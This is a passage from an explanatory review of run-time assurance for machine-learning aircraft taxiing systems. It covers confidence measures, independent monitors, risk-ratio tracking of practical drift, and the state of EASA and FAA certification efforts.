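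Asaadi, Denney and Pai reply that their model is relatively simple and abstract, which makes it open to inspection and formal verification. They set the links between variables themselves, because learning them from limited data can give several equally good answers. They also regard the checker as another component that engineers can assure by the same method, with its sensitivity and specificity as assurance measures. They left the question of whether the software implements the model correctly for later work.

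The reply is persuasive for the part of the model that is a table of probabilities for moving between nine positions, because an engineer can read the table and notice an impossible jump. It is much less persuasive for the 280 trees, which interpret the image. Applying the same method to the checker would help measure its errors, but more data from the same environments would not reveal the conditions missing from both models.

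Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, look for inconsistencies within a single image. Their network locates several known points on a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each, and software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. They adapted a check from satellite navigation, which rejects a set of measurements when no single position fits all of them well enough. The check relies more on runway geometry than on a second learned model. It would probably miss an error that moved all the points together in a plausible way.

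### Monitors that use other sensors

Collins Aerospace took a different route to independence in the same DARPA program. Its demonstration, according to Collins Aerospace, used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four run-time monitors, which are programs that check a system while it operates:

- A GPS monitor estimates cross-track error by adding up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
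- A computer-vision monitor finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- An inertial monitor works from measured acceleration when neither of the other position estimates is available.
- A confidence monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, and helps the aircraft to recover after an intervention.

A selector continually picks the position monitor with the highest confidence, and another component decides whether to intervene. The Collins team generated both from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. To test the design, the team used badly trained networks, such as one trained only on morning images that had to taxi at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) also reports that the architecture maintained safety despite defects in the network.

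Fog does not affect an inertial sensor, which is an advantage over the 2020 model. But each substitute has weaknesses. A constant error of 0.1 m/s in the measured sideways velocity produces a 2 m position error after 20 seconds, which is why the vision monitor resets the GPS estimate. The vision monitor, like the network, needs a visible centerline. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. The two designs are hard to rank because the Collins evidence is a set of demonstrations, while Asaadi and his co-authors reported error rates.

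Asaadi, Denney and Pai distinguish their assurance measure from a run-time monitor. A monitor checks a property, whereas the measure expresses confidence in the software's information about that property. The measure can combine several sources, including monitors such as the outlier flag. It also forecasts, while monitors typically describe the present. These distinctions are less clear in the Collins system, which compares the confidence of several monitors and intervenes based on a predicted cross-track error. The clearest remaining difference is that the 2020 model gives an explicit probability for the claim at each future step. An engineer could add GPS readings to that model as another observed variable, which looks like its most useful extension.

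### Combining confidence in separate assumptions

Another approach starts from a formal proof, for example that an aircraft stays on the runway if the network's error is below some bound and the steering responds as expected. During operation, it is uncertain whether those assumptions hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues proposed monitoring confidence in each assumption and combining the results. Since a system can remain safe after an assumption fails, the combined confidence should be a lower bound on the probability of safety.

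Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, did this for a simulated car climbing a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The underwater vehicle counted as safe if it stayed between 10 m and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated the probability that the vehicle was in a state covered by the proof, and another the probability that it was moving as its model predicted. The team adjusted each monitor's output to match observed frequencies, then tried several ways of combining the outputs.

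Multiplying the two confidences worked better than taking a weighted average. For the car, the average gap between stated confidence and actual safety was 0.13 with the product and 0.22 with the weighted average. For the underwater vehicle, the gaps were 0.11 and 0.19, but the better of the two monitors alone also had a gap of 0.11. The result is consistent with the problem averaging causes in the 2011 safety-case method. If two necessary assumptions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.2, their product is 0.18, but their equal average is 0.55.

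Ruchkin and colleagues also tuned the monitors to avoid overconfidence. In the underwater tests, this removed the product's overconfidence but made its figures too pessimistic, raising the average gap from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the same tuning barely reduced the overconfidence. They mention the 2020 dynamic Bayesian network as a source of well-calibrated confidence that could serve as one monitor in their framework. It could serve as a monitor, but sensitivity and specificity alone do not show that it is well calibrated.

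*GUARDIAN* (2026) applies formal guarantees to taxiing without relying on a probability. Its software filter calculates a set of states the aircraft could be in and changes the steering command when necessary to keep the aircraft on the runway. In a simulation at 5 m/s, small, deliberately harmful changes to the observations made an unprotected aircraft violate the safety limits. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point, and each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1-second control step. The protection depends on a bound on how far the observations can be disturbed, and that bound would be hard to justify for fog or an unfamiliar airport.

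## Using the numbers: stopping the aircraft and tracking risk in service

On the taxiing aircraft, a contingency management system (software that chooses a response when something goes wrong) turned the 2020 model's probability into a command to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues based the choice of command on the decision thresholds, including the 0.3 limit on the probability of a violation, and on a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the side of the runway, given that probability and the current state of the system. The same probability could therefore lead to different commands in different circumstances.

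A middle command is useful because stopping takes time. If the brakes slow an aircraft by 2 m/s every second, it needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 5 m/s and more than six seconds from 25 knots (about 13 m/s), but the model covers only the next two seconds. An aircraft that slows at the first sign of trouble gains time and captures more camera images per meter of runway.

The 2020 paper does not give the point at which the aircraft slows down, and the whole scheme relied on engineering judgment. Its authors planned to replace this with decision theory, which compares the expected cost of each option. In an invented example, a violation costs 10 units at normal speed and 4 at low speed, slowing down costs 1 unit in delay, and stopping costs 3 and prevents the violation. If p is the probability of a violation, the expected costs are

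continue: 10p

slow down: 1 + 4p

stop: 3

Slowing down has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.17 and 0.5, and stopping has the lowest when p exceeds 0.5. With these values, an unfamiliar image, which gives an uninformative p of 2/9, would lead the aircraft to slow down instead of carrying on.

Asaadi and colleagues built a display for the aircraft's safety observer crew from the plot of the assurance measure and refined it with feedback from the industrial partners. In the 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues list four items on the display: the forecast of the aircraft's true offset, the probability of a violation, the result of the check for unfamiliar images, and the command the system has chosen. An observer can therefore see whether a stop came from a predicted drift or an unfamiliar image.

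The slides show this display during several anomalies. In one, the aircraft reaches a runway intersection where there is no centerline to follow. In another, the aircraft veers off the centerline while shadows and worn or hidden markings make the line hard to see. The network was trained on clear and overcast weather, so the weather alone would not have predicted the trouble at the intersection. These are individual demonstrations, and the slides don't report how many stops were correct and how many were unnecessary.

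### The DARPA demonstrations

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests in the X-Plane flight simulator and on a small aircraft at the end of the program's first 18-month phase. The tasks were to follow the centerline and avoid obstacles on the runway. Three teams worked with Boeing on the tests: the University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; and SGT, the company through which Asaadi, Denney and Pai worked at NASA.

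On the real aircraft, the teams' software detected an obstacle and steered around it. It also detected an obscured camera view or noisy images and stopped the aircraft until taxiing was safe again. DARPA credits the three teams jointly and gives no error rates.

The obstacle result is not evidence for the 2020 assurance measure, because that measure does not cover obstacles. Stopping for an obscured camera is closer to the measure's purpose, but the other teams had methods that could have done the same. Collins, for instance, had the run-time monitors described in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020). The DARPA tests show that software of this general kind can run on an aircraft and stop it, but not how much benefit the probability provided beyond simpler monitors. Sandeep Neema, the program's manager, said the technologies needed important further work before real-world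 use, including more robustness to changes in the environment.

### From one run to years of service

In *Dynamic Assurance Cases: A Pathway to Trusted Autonomy* (2020), Denney and colleagues proposed a system architecture for assuring autonomous systems with learned components while they operate. They also introduced the dynamic assurance case, parts of which are updated with data from service. In the 2023 slides, the inner loop consists of updates during a mission, such as those the stop command depends on, and the outer loop consists of updates between missions.

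The outer loop deals with risk that can't be seen in any single run. Suppose an airport finds that the aircraft stops too often, so the operator raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4. Traffic moves faster and nothing bad happens. A few months later, the operator also lets the aircraft brake later. Each change looks harmless, and weeks without incident seem to confirm it, but the margin for error has shrunk. Safety engineers call this practical drift. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, compare it to driving above the speed limit because the rest of the traffic does, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

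To measure drift, they start from a diagram of how an accident could happen, in which causes lead to a hazard and the hazard leads to harm. Barriers are safeguards that stop the hazard from arising or from causing harm, and a barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed. Their example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, on a wet runway in poor visibility. The hazard is straying too far from the centerline, and the harm is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. The causes include a faulty controller and centerline markings that the camera cannot see.

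The two most important barriers in the example are "perception failover", which disconnects the neural network when it can no longer be trusted, and emergency braking, which acts after the aircraft has strayed. The calculation counts how often the barriers work over many operations and does not use the taxi probability itself.

### The worked example

All the figures are invented. During development, the perception failover works in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives it an integrity of 24/32, or 0.75. Denney and Pai represent this with a beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a success rate. It makes updating simple, because new successes and failures just add to the old ones:

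new integrity = (old successes + new successes) / (old trials + new trials)

After deployment, the operator lets the network stay connected longer than the design allowed, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. In the next ten operations, the failover breaks its requirement four times. The new integrity is (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42, or about 0.71.

The four failures may not have looked like failures to anyone at the airport. Denney and Pai insist on counting failures against the original requirement, even after the operator has relaxed it. If engineers rewrote the requirement to fit the new practice, late disconnections would count as successes and the data would no longer show the drift.

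The same four events also change the estimate for the cause. From earlier data, the chance of invisible markings was 10 in 200, or 0.05. Four more cases in ten operations raise it to 14 in 210, or about 0.067. Denney and Pai use both figures in the diagram to calculate the probability of an excursion. They divide that by the approved baseline to get a risk ratio, and a ratio above 1 means risk has risen.

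| Stage | Integrity of perception failover | Chance of invisible markings | Probability of excursion | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Network disconnected later | 0.71 | 0.067 | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.49 |
| Emergency braking also later | 0.71 | 0.067 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 15 |

In the second row, an excursion becomes about 50% more likely but stays in the "low" category of the risk matrix that aviation engineers use. The ratio shows an increase that the categories are too coarse to show. In the third row, the aircraft may stray further before it brakes, and the integrity of emergency braking falls to about 0.96. The probability of an excursion rises tenfold, even though 0.96 may still sound high. If nothing else changed, the integrity of braking must have been about 0.996 before, so its failure rate rose from about 4 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000.

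The increase of 1.49 times has two parts. The cause became 0.067/0.05 = 1.33 times as frequent, and the failover became 0.286/0.25 = 1.14 times as likely to fail. Their product is 1.52, close to the published ratio, so most of the increase came from the markings and not from the operator's decision. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, from drift in the operating environment. By that distinction, the 1.49 mainly reflects a changed environment, and restoring the old disconnection rule would remove only the smaller part of the increase.

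The two updates are also inconsistent. The failover's update counts all ten operations as occasions when it had to act, with six successes, but the update for the markings counts them as invisible only four times, once for each failure. If there were only four occasions, the failover failed on every one, its integrity falls to 24/36, or 0.67, and the same multiplication gives a risk ratio of about 1.8. If there were ten, the markings were invisible every time, the probability of invisible markings rises to 20/210, or 0.095, and the ratio is about 2.2. To make the updates consistent, an operator would have to record when a barrier was needed as well as when it failed.

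Denney and Pai also assume for the example that the baseline meets the target level of safety, which is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event per unit of operation. But the sample target they give elsewhere in the paper is 10⁻⁶ excursions per taxi operation, and the baseline is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 16 times higher. Part of the gap comes from the scenario, since they suppose that only 10% of operations take place in these conditions. Even so, the scenario would add 0.1 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, to the overall rate, which exceeds the target even without the other 90% of operations. The numbers are only illustrations, so this does not damage the method, but it shows that the risk can be too high even when the risk ratio is 1, because that ratio means only that the risk is no worse than before.

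### Rare events and small samples

A few dozen trials cannot establish a probability of one in a million. Even with no excursions, it would take about three million independent operations to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the probabilities of more common events in the diagram gives an estimate without waiting for excursions, but its accuracy depends on those probabilities and the assumptions that connect them. If heavy rain hides the markings and also makes braking less effective, two barriers may fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the probability of an excursion. The 2023 slides list dependencies between barriers as a planned extension.

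Denney and Pai accept that concerns about numerical methods for such rare events are legitimate, but argue that relative measures such as the risk ratio are a step toward getting around them. This argument has some merit, because if the model makes every excursion probability five times too low, dividing one probability by another cancels the error, and an engineer can still learn that risk has doubled. But division doesn't cancel an error that changes over time or the chance variation in a small sample.

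That variation is large here. A failover whose integrity had stayed at 0.75 would fail four or more times in ten operations about 22% of the time, so the data are weak evidence that the operator's change had any effect. The updated failure probability is 0.286 with a standard deviation of 0.069, which gives a two-standard-deviation range of about 0.15 to 0.42. The failover's contribution to the risk ratio could then be anything from 0.6, a clear improvement, to 1.7.

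The suggested alarm has the same weakness. Denney and Pai propose that the failover should fail no more than twice in ten operations, a deliberately strict limit. At an integrity of 0.75, the failover would exceed that limit in about 47% of ten-operation runs, even without drift.

More data would help, but the updating formula pools tests from before the operator's change with operations after it, as if both came from the same failover. If there had been 320 tests with the same success rate, the four failures would have lowered the integrity only from 0.75 to 0.745. The longer a system's test record, the more slowly it would show drift. To detect a change, it seems better to compare recent operations separately with the baseline. Denney and Pai's proposal to fit a trend line to successive risk ratios would partly do this, although each ratio would still include the old tests.

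The theory uses full distributions, but the prototype in AdvoCATE passes only their averages through the diagram, so a figure based on ten operations looks as certain as one based on ten thousand. Denney and Pai plan to make it carry the uncertainty through. Until then, a line about these models in the 2023 slides, "The goal is insight, not numbers", is sound advice for reading a result such as 1.5998 × 10⁻⁵.

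### Deciding what to change

The 2023 slides contain an earlier rule for updating. If an event happened in 10 of 200 missions, engineers would expect two cases in the next 40 and would leave the estimate alone unless they saw more. If they saw six, they would raise the estimate to 16/240 and expect 2.7 cases in the following 40, which rounds to three. Three cases would have triggered an update before but would now count as normal, so the limit can drift with the data. The 2024 risk ratio is better here because it always compares risk with the approved baseline.

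The right response depends on the target level of safety. If the risk of the harmful event rises above the target, the slides recommend ceasing operation. If the risk rises but stays below the target, the operator can strengthen the weak barriers or accept the risk. If the causes and barriers perform as expected or better and the overall risk does not rise, the design may be more cautious than necessary. This last case matters commercially because it could justify openly relaxing a barrier instead of letting it weaken gradually.

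The written argument can reflect these results without a rewrite. In AdvoCATE, engineers can attach a condition to a piece of evidence, such as a monitor having received a signal for the last three time steps. The software colors the evidence green, orange or red as data arrive, and the colors spread upward to the claims. Under the strict rule, one red claim makes the claim above it red. This avoids the fault in the 2011 method, where an average could hide the loss of an essential part. The slides also offer a permissive rule, under which a claim turns red only if none of its supporting claims is green. As written, the permissive rule gives no color to a claim with one red and one green supporting claim, so an engineer would have to settle that case before using the rule.

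### Certification since 2024

In 2025 Boeing tested automatic taxiing at NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers in a trailer sent taxi instructions to a Cessna Caravan, and the pilots either carried them out by hand or let the "auto taxi" system steer. Boeing (2025) says pilots would constantly monitor such a system, as they do with an autopilot. It does not mention a run-time confidence figure or any connection with the work of Asaadi, Denney and Pai.

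The tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on requirements for safety-related AI, according to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. The example system in EASA's guidance receives a clearance by radio, reads it back, plans a route and steers the aircraft from the gate to the runway, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. This is a much larger task than following one centerline, and a single probability of staying within 2 m would cover little of it.

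EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and closed public comment on them in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's June 2026 concept paper extends its guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no person present.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer contrast this approach, which starts from general standards, with that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which starts from individual applications. In its guidance, EASA asks for measurable bounds on how well a network performs on new data. Engineers establish these bounds before approval, whereas the taxi probability changes with every image. EASA mentions run-time monitors as one of several methods that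 might help an applicant comply. The FAA has agreed on a way to approve a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, a function whose failure would have minor consequences.

Pai and thirteen colleagues wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report advising the FAA (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024). Its summary covers evidence from development and verification, such as representative data, tested performance and correct implementation. An appendix covers tools for run-time monitoring. The report deliberately leaves open how much evidence is enough, which a threshold such as 0.3 is meant to settle for one system.

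The FAA sponsored two research reports published in 2026. In one, Paul, Prince and colleagues use the Overarching Properties, a set of general conditions for approval, to organize the case for an aerospace system that contains machine learning. The other, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, evaluates current verification and validation methods. As research, neither report can require a manufacturer to compute confidence during operation.

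The standard that could eventually settle the matter is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Kirov's 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, described it as still in development. For now, a company that wanted a regulator to give weight to a run-time probability would probably have to propose it for its own aircraft and defend both the model and the threshold.
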